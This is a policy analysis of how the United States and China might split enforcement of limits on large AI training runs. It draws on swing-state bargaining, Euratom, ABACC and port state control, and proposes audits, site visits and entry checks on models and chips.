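Indonesia and Brazil founded WAICO, but that doesn't give Beijing much control over the compute in either country. The 2,300 chips that Shanghai-based INF Tech was renting in an Indonesian data centre came from Nvidia, so Washington has more leverage there than Beijing, apart from Beijing's influence over INF Tech itself. In Brazil, TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has announced a data-centre investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). Brazil also has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, which gives both superpowers a reason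 to stay on good terms with it.

These examples show why formal membership is a bad basis for dividing the work. It would assign the Indonesian data centre to China and all of India to the United States. Dividing the work by leverage would give Washington a strong claim to the data centre and an uncertain one to an Indian company that trains its own model.

### How buyers play suppliers off

Gheorghe studied a similar problem in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). In Gheorghe's theory, buyers want technology that could help them build a bomb, and suppliers compete to sell it. The great powers act as "thwarters" that try to limit what suppliers sell and attach safeguards to whatever is still sold.

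A supplier with many competitors worries about losing the sale, so the buyer can start a bidding war and may get a lower price, better equipment and looser terms of use. Of these, the looser terms do the most to spread weapons. Even a buyer that negotiates with just one supplier benefits, because the supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

Thwarting nuclear proliferation works best when one great power dominates and worst when there are several. When there are two, it works less well the more intense their rivalry, because bitter rivals struggle to agree on limits for their suppliers. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, when the US-Soviet rivalry was at its worst, and two from 1975 to 1990, after relations had improved. From 1991 to 2014, under American dominance, one state acquired them and one gave them up.

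The numbers support the theory less strongly than they seem to, because two of the first seven nuclear states were the United States and the Soviet Union. Without them, the early rate falls from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every six, compared with one every eight in the later Cold War. The contrast is much clearer with the period of American dominance, which had one new nuclear state in 24 years. This counts against divided enforcement, which assumes two strong rivals.

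Swing states have little bargaining power when they buy advanced chips, because Nvidia and other American designers dominate the market and Huawei has few to export. They have a great deal when choosing models, since several Chinese companies give theirs away. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news site, expects AI to split in the same uneven way, because governments can count and stop chips but nobody can recall an open model. Swing states' bargaining position will improve as Chinese chip production grows.

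AI also makes thwarting more awkward for the superpowers. In the 1970s, Washington and Moscow often had to restrain other suppliers, such as France and West Germany. Now the superpowers' own companies are the main suppliers of AI chips, cloud services and models. To refuse a dangerous customer in Riyadh or Jakarta, each government would have to block sales that its own firms want, knowing that the rival's firms might make them instead.

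Swing states can also provide AI audits and certification themselves. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) defines technological swing states as middle powers with real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both sides. Even developers only partly understand their most advanced models, and neither superpower can reliably verify what the other has. Tran argues that this uncertainty gives authority to whoever runs trusted audits and certification, and that countries such as Singapore, India and South Korea can do so.

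Tran identifies three strategies. A state can delay its commitments until it is clear which technology and rules will prevail. It can side with one superpower on some matters and keep its distance on others, as Singapore does by belonging to Pax Silica while building on Qwen. Or it can mediate between the two sets of rules, for instance by offering an audit that both blocs accept.

Mediation would help divided enforcement, but delay and partial alignment would usually harm it. A state that hasn't decided which superpower's rules to follow may follow neither for now. It also has a reason to keep its position vague, because each superpower has to court it only while that superpower thinks the state might side with the other. A firm rule assigning the state's data centres to one of them would end that advantage.

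### Competing with looser oversight

Each patron can attract a client with chips, money and training, or by demanding less supervision. Suppose that the American offer is worth *u* to a swing state and the Chinese offer is worth *h*. The oversight that comes with them, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors, costs the state *x* under American rules and *y* under Chinese rules. It will choose the American offer if *u* − *x* > *h* − *y*, or

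*x* < *y* + (*u* − *h*).

The extra oversight Washington can demand, compared with Beijing, is therefore limited by how much better its technology is. With invented values of 10 for *u* and 6 for *h*, American technology is ahead by 4. If both patrons demand oversight that imposes a burden of 5, the state gains 5 from the American offer and 1 from the Chinese one, so it buys American. If Beijing then drops its demands, the Chinese offer is worth 6, and Washington has to cut its burden below 4 to keep the customer. If Chinese chips also improve until *h* is 9, Washington has to cut it below 1.

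This can happen even if neither government wants dangerous projects. Each may think that a country would be more dangerous in the rival's bloc than under its own loose supervision, and so concede a little each time a contract is at stake.

There are already signs of such competition. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. Carnegie describes Pax Silica as an about-turn because it promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology. The June statement then offered them the chance to avoid strict regulation alongside others. The United States has also relaxed its AI chip curbs on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline listed alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Washington was similarly lenient about Pakistan's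 nuclear programme in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

In a position paper sent to the United Nations in July 2026, China says that all countries may "independently choose" how they develop digital technology, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). This position appeals to swing states that resent American conditions, but it would embarrass Beijing if China later had to order a WAICO member to close a data centre.

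However, Washington has kept some restrictions. Its November licensing rules for countries such as Singapore and Brazil were meant to keep chips from China, as were many of its earlier conditions on G42. American officials are strict about whether data centres in these countries serve Chinese customers, but have asked far less about what local developers train there. If that continues, a dangerous Emirati project with no Chinese links could face fewer obstacles from Washington than a harmless one with a Chinese investor.

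### Three ways to deal with them

The superpowers could assign each swing state to one patron, give both patrons rights there, or make chip supplies depend on a common set of minimum rules. All three require trust, but for different things:

| Answer | What each superpower must trust the other to do | What the host state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One patron for each state | Police its clients properly and leave the rival's clients alone | Its choice of supplier |
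| Rights for both patrons | Use its access only against dangerous projects | Control over who enters its data centres |
| Supply tied to common rules | Refuse sales to states that break the rules | The freedom to have weaker rules |

Assigning each state to either the United States or China keeps their enforcement most separate, so neither government has to worry about the other's inspectors. But the two would have to agree on a list, and Beijing would do badly if it assigned states according to who supplies their chips. If Singapore were assigned to the United States, American officials would also police data centres that belong to Chinese companies. Beijing would have to trust them not to use that authority to drive the companies out.

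Washington's draft letter is a one-sided version of this answer, and Singapore's reaction suggests how it could fail. According to Caixin, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica did not mean choosing between the superpowers, then in August told it to choose. Caixin argues that Singapore can't comply, because a ban on Chinese models would badly damage its economy without keeping them out. Caixin also says that Singapore received the letter, whereas earlier reports described an unsent draft. Whether or not it was sent, a state that has seen its patron change the terms once will be slower to give up its second supplier. The order on Fable 5 gave such states another reason to keep that supplier, because it cut off foreigners in the same month that Pax Silica expanded (Combs 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

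If both patrons had rights, China could investigate a run in Abu Dhabi that the Americans had ignored, and vice versa. This reduces the danger of light policing but brings back part of the access problem from joint enforcement. A Chinese inspector might learn fewer American secrets in the UAE than in Virginia, but Microsoft and OpenAI use data centres in both places. The two governments would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. Letting either one stop a run would allow Beijing to shut down an American company's best customers, while requiring both to agree would let each protect its own clients. This answer needs the most trust of the three, perhaps nearly as much as full joint enforcement.

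The third answer sets a minimum for *y* in the inequality above, so that Beijing can't win customers by setting no conditions. The superpowers would agree on a few minimum rules. A host government might have to know about every large training run in advance, check who the customer is and stop runs above the ceiling. Companies in both blocs would sell advanced chips only to states with these rules. The host would enforce them, and neither superpower would need inspectors in the other's facilities.

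Each side would still have to trust the other to keep its promise not to sell. An order for 20,000 chips would be worth $600 million at an assumed $30,000 each, so a supplier would be reluctant to refuse it. But the rival is more likely to notice a large shipment and a new data centre than to notice that officials quietly ignored a training run. Beijing would currently be taking the larger risk. If China broke its promise, the American refusal would still work, because Huawei could replace only a small part of what Nvidia had refused to sell. American companies, however, could fill the whole order if the United States broke its promise. Washington's advantage will shrink if Chinese exports grow.

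Attaching safety conditions to supplies has some precedent. When Microsoft invested in G42, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the safe development and use of AI. A common rule would extend that idea to other companies and to Chinese suppliers. It would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download without buying them. It would also look hypocritical while the United States has no national law against dangerous training runs.

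Even so, tying supply to common rules seems the best of the three options as long as a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Assignment would require swing states to give up more than most of them will accept, and shared rights depend on trust that the superpowers don't have.

### The objection from consent

All of these answers are deals between two governments about what is allowed in other countries. The states without nuclear weapons in the NPT at least agreed to join it. Under divided enforcement, Washington and Beijing could decide which of them would police Malaysian or Brazilian companies without including Malaysia or Brazil in the talks. A Malaysian official could reasonably object that the country might lose its chips for exceeding a ceiling it had never agreed to and had no vote in setting.

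The objection also matters in practice. Police in Johor answer to Malaysia, and inspectors need Malaysia's permission to enter a building there. A government that sees the rules as an imposition can obey them slowly, or keep its own officials from learning what local companies are doing. Enforcers could then only threaten to withhold chips, and withholding them would take effect long after a hundred-day training run had finished.

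Citizens may object even when their government agrees. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub. The site would cover 16.2 square kilometres, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. A factory zone differs from a limit on AI training, but a later Philippine government could use similar anger as a reason to leave an agreement.

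One reply is that rivalry between the superpowers gives these states more say than a single dominant power would. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, and the UAE has obtained American chips that officials in Washington were once reluctant to sell. In Gheorghe's terms, swing states are buyers in a market with two anxious sellers. They could demand a vote on the rules, or cheap access to approved models in return for following the rules.

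That reply works much better for some states than for others. The UAE can offer money and energy, and Kazakhstan has minerals, but Laos and Cameroon have less to bargain with. The bargaining power also comes from the same competition in oversight that weakens enforcement. A swing state that uses it to win looser rules for its companies gains a say in a way that harms everyone else.

Swing states could also serve as neutral hosts. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) argues that governments gain influence by hosting meetings between rivals and that Western officials mistake dealing with both sides for indecision. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), for example, works with American, Chinese and Indian AI initiatives without fully adopting any of them. In 2025, Singapore hosted American and Chinese researchers who helped write the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of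 priorities for AI safety research.

Turobov's analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including ASEAN, the African Union and NATO, found that these bodies wanted similar results but used different methods. Common minimum rules might therefore be easier to accept if they specified a result, such as that a government must know about any large run before it ends, and let each state decide how to achieve it. However, the documents show only what organisations are willing to write down, which is easier than closing a profitable company. A neutral host also has to be strict with its own firms, and Singapore would be less convincing in that role if its courts and regulators had been lenient with Megaspeed.

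### Allies that do not want to be in a bloc

Not every American ally is part of an American bloc. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, shortly after the European Commission adopted a package of measures on "technological sovereignty". The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to that sovereignty. According to Caixin, the declaration and technological sovereignty are compatible only until somebody forces Europe to choose between them.

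Europe also has a law written specifically for advanced general-purpose models, which both superpowers lack. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. If the imagined firm were French and meant to sell its model in Europe, the Commission should hear of the run before the American government did. American officials would be in a weak position to tell the Europeans how to police it, because they rely on a voluntary accord at home.

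The Europeans have leverage because neither superpower can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. Caixin argues that they are giving this leverage to the United States and getting almost nothing in return, and that it would be stronger if the EU controlled it instead of the Netherlands alone. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly finds that Europe loses bargaining power because it has no united semiconductor policy. Japan has comparable leverage because two Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. These allies help the United States keep chips from China, but they have not agreed to let it judge their companies.

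The design could recognise Europe as a third enforcer that polices its own territory. European governments would find this much easier to accept, and the Commission already has some of the necessary powers. But each additional enforcer adds boundaries that a project could cross. Two enforcers have one boundary between them, three have three, and four have six. If India asked for the same status as Europe, the superpowers would need six sets of rules for cross-border projects instead of one, or a single set that all four enforcers accepted.

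## Checks that could replace joint operations

Each enforcer would judge the companies in its own bloc, however many enforcers there are, and its rival would have little more than that enforcer's word that it had judged them strictly. Governments have faced this problem before. Western European countries inspected their own nuclear plants during the Cold War, neighbours Argentina and Brazil ran rival nuclear programmes, and merchant ships sail under the rules of whichever country registers them. In each case, another party eventually gained the right to check, without joint raids.

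### Euratom and its outside accountant

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began work in 1958 in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Its inspectors, who now belong to the European Commission, check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its declared use. The United States, then the largest supplier of such material, wanted proof that its exports stayed civilian. Euratom was also a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb, according to an article by a Commission legal officer in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026).

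In the NPT talks, Soviet negotiators objected that Euratom, a group of American allies, would be inspecting itself. Hughes (1967) told the US State Department in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* that they insisted the treaty name only the IAEA. Some American officials also feared that if the treaty accepted Euratom's inspections as sufficient, other groups of states would set up friendly inspectorates. But West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, because some inspectors could be Soviet citizens.

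The dispute lasted for years. Bunn (2006), who was one of the American negotiators, recalls it in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. An official at the US arms control agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants, who would check the bookkeepers' work from time to time. The Euratom countries could not agree on this, and the two superpowers left the inspection article blank in the identical draft treaties they submitted in August 1967.

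In informal talks that year, a Soviet delegate, Roland Timerbaev, proposed that countries could accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other States". This wording would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Neither delegation had permission to make such a deal, so each reported the draft to its capital as the other side's proposal. An American ambassador recommended the text because it let the Euratom countries bargain collectively (Schaetzel (1967), in *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). According to the IAEA, Moscow was willing to accept inspection of its allies if West Germany was inspected too. Moscow still refused inspection of its own civilian plants.

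In the final arrangement, plant operators report to the Commission, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA updates every month. The IAEA takes account of Euratom's work but makes its own measurements. At first its inspectors often watched Euratom's inspectors or worked beside them, which wasted a lot of effort. Thorstensen and Chitumbo write in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the two bodies probably took more than 600 samples in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough.

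In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom adopted the principle of "one job, one person", with quality controls so that each could rely on the other's work. The IAEA's effort in Euratom countries fell from about 3,000 inspection days a year to 1,200, partly because two large plants closed. The IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions, and its head, Hans Blix, told its board that simply delegating the work to Euratom "would not be acceptable".

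The main weakness was that both bodies mostly checked material that operators had declared. Iraq had hidden a great deal from inspectors who worked this way. A further agreement, in force since 2004, lets the IAEA visit more places in the Euratom countries, sometimes at less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work.

### An auditor for each bloc

An AI version could leave each superpower to do all the policing in its own bloc and add an outside body to audit it. Each bloc's inspectors would list the data centres above an agreed size and record what they found. The auditor would choose some sites at random, visit them and repeat the checks. For the imagined run on 20,000 chips, it would compare the cloud company's logs with the American officials' records. It would then tell Beijing how many of the American findings had held up, without naming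 the sites or customers.

The auditor would not need to visit many sites to make leniency a bad bet. In the earlier two-year example, honest policing was worth 14 to Washington, and leniency was worth 9 a year until China found out. If an audit after the first year exposes leniency with probability *d*, being lenient is worth

9 + 9(1 − *d*),

which is less than 14 if *d* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Suppose that officials have wrongly cleared one site in 20. An auditor who visits 12 sites at random has a 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

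This assumes that the auditor recognises a bad decision and that the list is complete. A lenient government could leave a favoured data centre off the list, much as a state could leave a nuclear site undeclared. The auditor would need other evidence, such as electricity records, satellite images or the chip registry that Belfield proposed, and a right to visit undeclared sites. Military sites would be the hardest to include. Euratom excludes material that France uses for defence, and both superpowers would probably demand a similar exemption for their armed forces.

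The auditor would learn a lot about both blocs, but each rival would officially learn only a pass rate, so each would have to trust the auditor's staff not to sell or leak what they saw. No such auditor exists today, and neither superpower would accept the other's group of partners as one. Technically skilled countries that deal with both sides, such as Singapore, could supply some of the staff. It might be easier to start with data centres in allied countries, since the Soviet Union was willing to let nuclear inspectors into its allies' territory while it still refused them at home.

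### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

By the late 1980s Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, and neither had joined the NPT. In 1990 their officials planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Instead, the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Marzo, an ABACC official, recalls the 1990 plan in the talk *Afternoon Session*.

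ABACC calls on experts who otherwise work in Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear industries. Experts from each country inspect the other's sites. Marzo explained that the agency tries to send a specialist in nuclear accounting with one who knows how that type of plant works, because the second is more likely to notice a change in the plant's design. The senior posts are also in pairs, and the top job alternates between the countries each year.

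Brazil and Argentina exchange nearly equal numbers of visits. In 2009, Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentine experts made 60 to Brazil, according to IPS. In 2020, despite the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections, which took 889 inspector-days including preparation and reports (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021, in *30 years of ABACC*). ABACC's budget is only about $5 million a year.

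If inspectors find a discrepancy they can't resolve, ABACC's staff report it to a commission with two members from each country. The commission informs the country concerned, which must correct any breach. Since 1994 the IAEA has also verified ABACC's findings. This protects other countries in case the two neighbours agree to overlook each other's cheating. It also led to duplication at first, and Marzo complained of five or six inspectors crowding into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material.

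One reason Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of each other's nuclear plants is that they competed for prestige but were not mortal enemies (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*). They settled a bitter dispute over dams in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement a year later. After both countries returned to civilian rule, the new presidents got on well and allowed visits to enrichment plants. Officials and experts met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, and designed much of the inspection system before the governments adopted it (Nuclear Engineering International). Neither country had a bomb to give up, so neither would lose a military lead by opening its plants.

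The United States and China have few of these advantages. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. One of them doubted that such an agency would work elsewhere. The two countries' new AI talks might in time help make their technical systems compatible, but their armed forces are preparing for a possible war with each other.

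### Visits to a few sites

Washington and Beijing could still copy a small part of ABACC. The safest places to start would be sites where one side says it has stopped a project. If the rival receives a two-line notice and suspects the project has moved to another building, a visit could settle some of the doubt.

The government that closed the project would invite two inspectors from the other side, one who knew data centres and one who had trained large models. They would have an escort while they checked the chips' identity numbers, saw whether the machines were idle or in use by a new customer, and read an agreed part of the logs. They could return once at short notice during the next few months. Each side might receive three such visits a year.

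The inspectors would learn the layout of a commercial data centre and perhaps who else rented space in it, but they would not see active projects or choose enforcement targets. The host would have to trust them not to plant a device or recruit an engineer. The inspectors might also worry that they were not seeing the real machines, which is a reasonable worry since smugglers allegedly showed American officials dummy servers.

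These visits would be shared inspections, so they would add a little joint enforcement to the design. They could not replace an auditor, because they would reveal nothing about a project that the host had chosen to ignore. They would be useful because they would let a government get credit for an expensive closure.

ABACC has gone much further than this. It covers all nuclear activity in Brazil and Argentina, and carries out unannounced inspections at an enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base. Marzo said that military secrets and the chain of command caused many practical difficulties there. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's inspectors on a military base, even if a data centre there also trains commercial models.

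### How ports came to police other countries' ships

The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, has the main duty to make sure the ship is safe. But an owner can choose where to register, and the ship may never visit that country. Registries earn fees from the ships they register, so some attracted owners with low costs and loose supervision, and strict registries lost business to them. Swing states could compete for AI companies in much the same way.

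In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Liberia was supposed to supervise the ship, but France suffered most of the damage. International conventions already allowed officials to check foreign ships in their ports. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to do this systematically and share the results. Other regions later adopted similar agreements.

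An inspector usually begins by checking the ship's certificates and general condition. If there are "clear grounds" for concern, such as a crew that does not know basic safety procedures, the inspector can examine the ship in more detail (Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025)). Officials can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it and, after repeated detentions, ban it from the region's ports.

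The Paris MoU (2026) also grades registries, placing each flag on a white, grey or black list based on its ships' inspections and detentions over three years, if they had at least 30 inspections. A lenient registry therefore cannot keep its record private. China carries out such inspections and has an interest in the results. Its maritime authorities publish data on foreign ships in Chinese ports and on how Chinese ships perform in inspections abroad (CNSS, *2025 China Port State Control Data Analysis Annual Report Officially Released*, 2026).

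Inspectors in the Paris MoU region detained ships in 4.18 per cent of inspections in 2025 (Paris MoU, 2026). The rate was 4.25 per cent in 2022, 3.81 per cent in 2023 and 4.03 per cent in 2024, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on european port state control body*. The region banned 19 ships in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024 and about 26 a year in 2016–18. Ships registered in Comoros, Tanzania and Togo had the most bans in 2016–18 (Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*).

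The Asia-Pacific equivalent, the Tokyo MOU, inspected 19,980 ships in 2025. It says its work has helped eliminate unsafe shipping, and cites a falling accident rate that is strongly correlated with the detention rate (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). This is its own assessment, and newer ships or better navigation equipment could also have reduced accidents. In the same year's report, the Tokyo MOU worried that the number of under-performing ships had risen for three years.

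Detentions in the region grew from 526 in 2021 to 1,255 in 2025, according to LMITAC's *PSC detentions* (2026), which summarises a study by safety-equipment suppliers. The suppliers have an interest in alarming shipowners, and the pandemic makes 2021 a poor baseline. The Black Sea, where there is a war, had a detention rate of 6.78 per cent in 2025, its highest since 2007 (IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*).

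These rates are evidence that ports still catch many dangerous ships whose flag states had let them sail. We can't judge from them alone whether ships have become safer, because inspectors look for risky ships and the rate may rise when they get better at finding them. Port inspections have limited the harm from lax registries but have not put those registries out of business.

### Checks when models and chips arrive

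Each bloc could check the other's AI products when they reach its own market, just as a port inspector in Rotterdam can stop a Liberian ship without Liberia's permission. The United States could then test a Chinese product without entering a Chinese laboratory or getting Beijing's approval.

A Chinese developer that wants American cloud companies to offer its new model would first submit the results of its domestic tests. American testers would then give the model a short set of dangerous tasks, and test it more thoroughly if it did unexpectedly well or its safeguards failed. A model that failed would stay off American clouds until the developer fixed it, and a developer with several failures could face a ban. Each bloc could also publish the failure rate for the other's models, much like the list of flags. MacCarthy's proposal to test foreign open models before American sites host them could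 be a first step.

Chips would need a different check. When a shipment arrived, customs officers would compare the chips' identity numbers with the seller's register and record the buyer. The importing government would learn how much compute was arriving and for whom. If it reported mismatched numbers, the exporting government would learn that somebody had diverted the chips. China has little reason to report smuggled Nvidia chips at present, so the reporting would work only if China got something in return, such as faster approval of legal purchases.

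Entry checks reveal little beyond what a company has already chosen to sell. The main fear is that officials would use them to keep out competitors. Shipping rules address this by requiring port officials to tell the flag state why they detained a ship and by letting owners claim compensation for undue delay. AI developers would want similar rights, but a government might refuse to explain a failed test if the explanation would help someone build a weapon.

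The larger problem is that a model can be useful without entering the other bloc's market, whereas a ship has to dock to unload its cargo. Anyone can download an open model, and a group in China's bloc can attack an American hospital with a model it keeps on its own machines. Entry checks could pressure companies that want foreign customers, but not a secret project, which has none.

The earlier threshold offers a rough way to compare the checks. The table keeps the benefit of divided enforcement at 6 and uses invented losses for a government whose rival cheats:

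| Check | What the rival learns | New trust required | Loss | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only what it finds itself | None | 2 | 0.25 |
| Checks on entry | Quality of imported models, number of chips | Tests are not trade barriers | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Outside auditor | How many sampled findings held up | Auditor's staff do not leak | 3 | 0.33 |
| Visits to closed sites | Layout and some records of those sites | Inspectors do not spy | 4 | 0.40 |

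All of these are well below the 0.60 for joint enforcement. Each check requires slightly more trust, but it can also increase trust. Chinese officials who were only 20 per cent confident in unchecked American policing would refuse the bare division. If an auditor raised their confidence to 40 per cent, they would accept the audited version, which requires only 33 per cent. At 30 per cent, they would still refuse.

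### What happens when a bloc does not act

Detecting a failure helps little unless someone acts on it. Suppose that on the tenth day of the imagined hundred-day training run, Beijing learns of the run and suspects that Washington is ignoring it. Beijing would first send a notice through the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026. That channel now covers incidents but not training runs, so it would have to be expanded. As with notices about cross-border projects, Beijing would not have to reveal its sources.

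Washington would then have a deadline, for which the Euratom treaty offers a useful precedent. Under the treaty, if someone opposes an inspection, the president of the European Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to compel it. Washington could likewise have three days to pause the run and another two weeks to decide whether it broke the limit. A pause is much easier to accept than a closure because the firm can save the partly trained model and continue later. At two dollars per chip-hour, a mistaken pause would waste about $960,000 a day. If Washington did nothing, more than a quarter of the run would be complete when the second deadline passed.

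The two governments might still disagree about whether Washington had acted. The auditor could report whether the chips had stopped without deciding who was at fault. Nuclear inspectors haven't fully solved this problem either. No court can settle a dispute between the IAEA and a state over an inspection agreement. The agreements provide for arbitration panels, but nobody has ever brought a case to one, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council, where both superpowers have a veto.

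If the run continued, Beijing could withhold supplies or trade. There is precedent in nuclear enforcement, where the IAEA's board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of nuclear materials, and the Commission can withdraw material from an operator. Either superpower could start with the firm and its cloud company, then widen the measure if the host government protected them. The United States could block sales of new chips to a cloud company in China's bloc. China has few chips to withhold, so it would have to restrict rare earths, access to its market or orders from Chinese customers. These measures would probably work too slowly to stop this run, but they could make a government more reluctant to ignore the next one.

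Enforcers may also hesitate to use their stronger powers. The Commission has formally sanctioned nuclear operators in eight cases. It issued only a warning in seven of them, and in the eighth it placed a German fuel company under administration in 1990. Warnings may work well inside a community with a common court, but a rival superpower could ignore them more easily.

The last step would be to suspend part of the arrangement. Beijing could stop sending notices, end American site visits or relax its limits on commercial training runs until Washington stopped the disputed run. It should not respond by leaving a pathogen project alone, because that would endanger China as well. The suspension could be short, because in the earlier prisoner's dilemma a government gains 2 from a year of secret leniency but loses 7 in a year when both sides are lenient, compared with a year of honest policing.

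The agreement should not give either superpower an unconditional right to act inside the other's bloc. With such a right, China could sabotage a Japanese data centre whenever it decided American policing had failed. Washington would again have to trust China to choose its targets honestly and use force with restraint, which divided enforcement is meant to avoid. If the risk of a wrongful attack raised Washington's possible loss from 2 to 9, the threshold would rise to 0.60, the same as for joint enforcement, but Washington would not have the shared evidence or the veto that a joint design provides. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty attaches conditions to such attacks.

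The right would also do harm before anyone used it. Chinese hackers would need to break into a data centre's network in advance to be ready to sabotage it, and American officials could not tell whether the hackers were there to stop a dangerous model, steal a commercial one or prepare for war. Each side would hide more from the other, which would make audits and visits harder. Japan would also object, since it would not have agreed to an attack on its territory.

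A government that believed a training run was about to cause a catastrophe might attack it whatever the agreement said. But without a standing right to do so, it would have to justify the attack as an emergency measure and risk retaliation, so it would have good reason to try the notice and deadline first.
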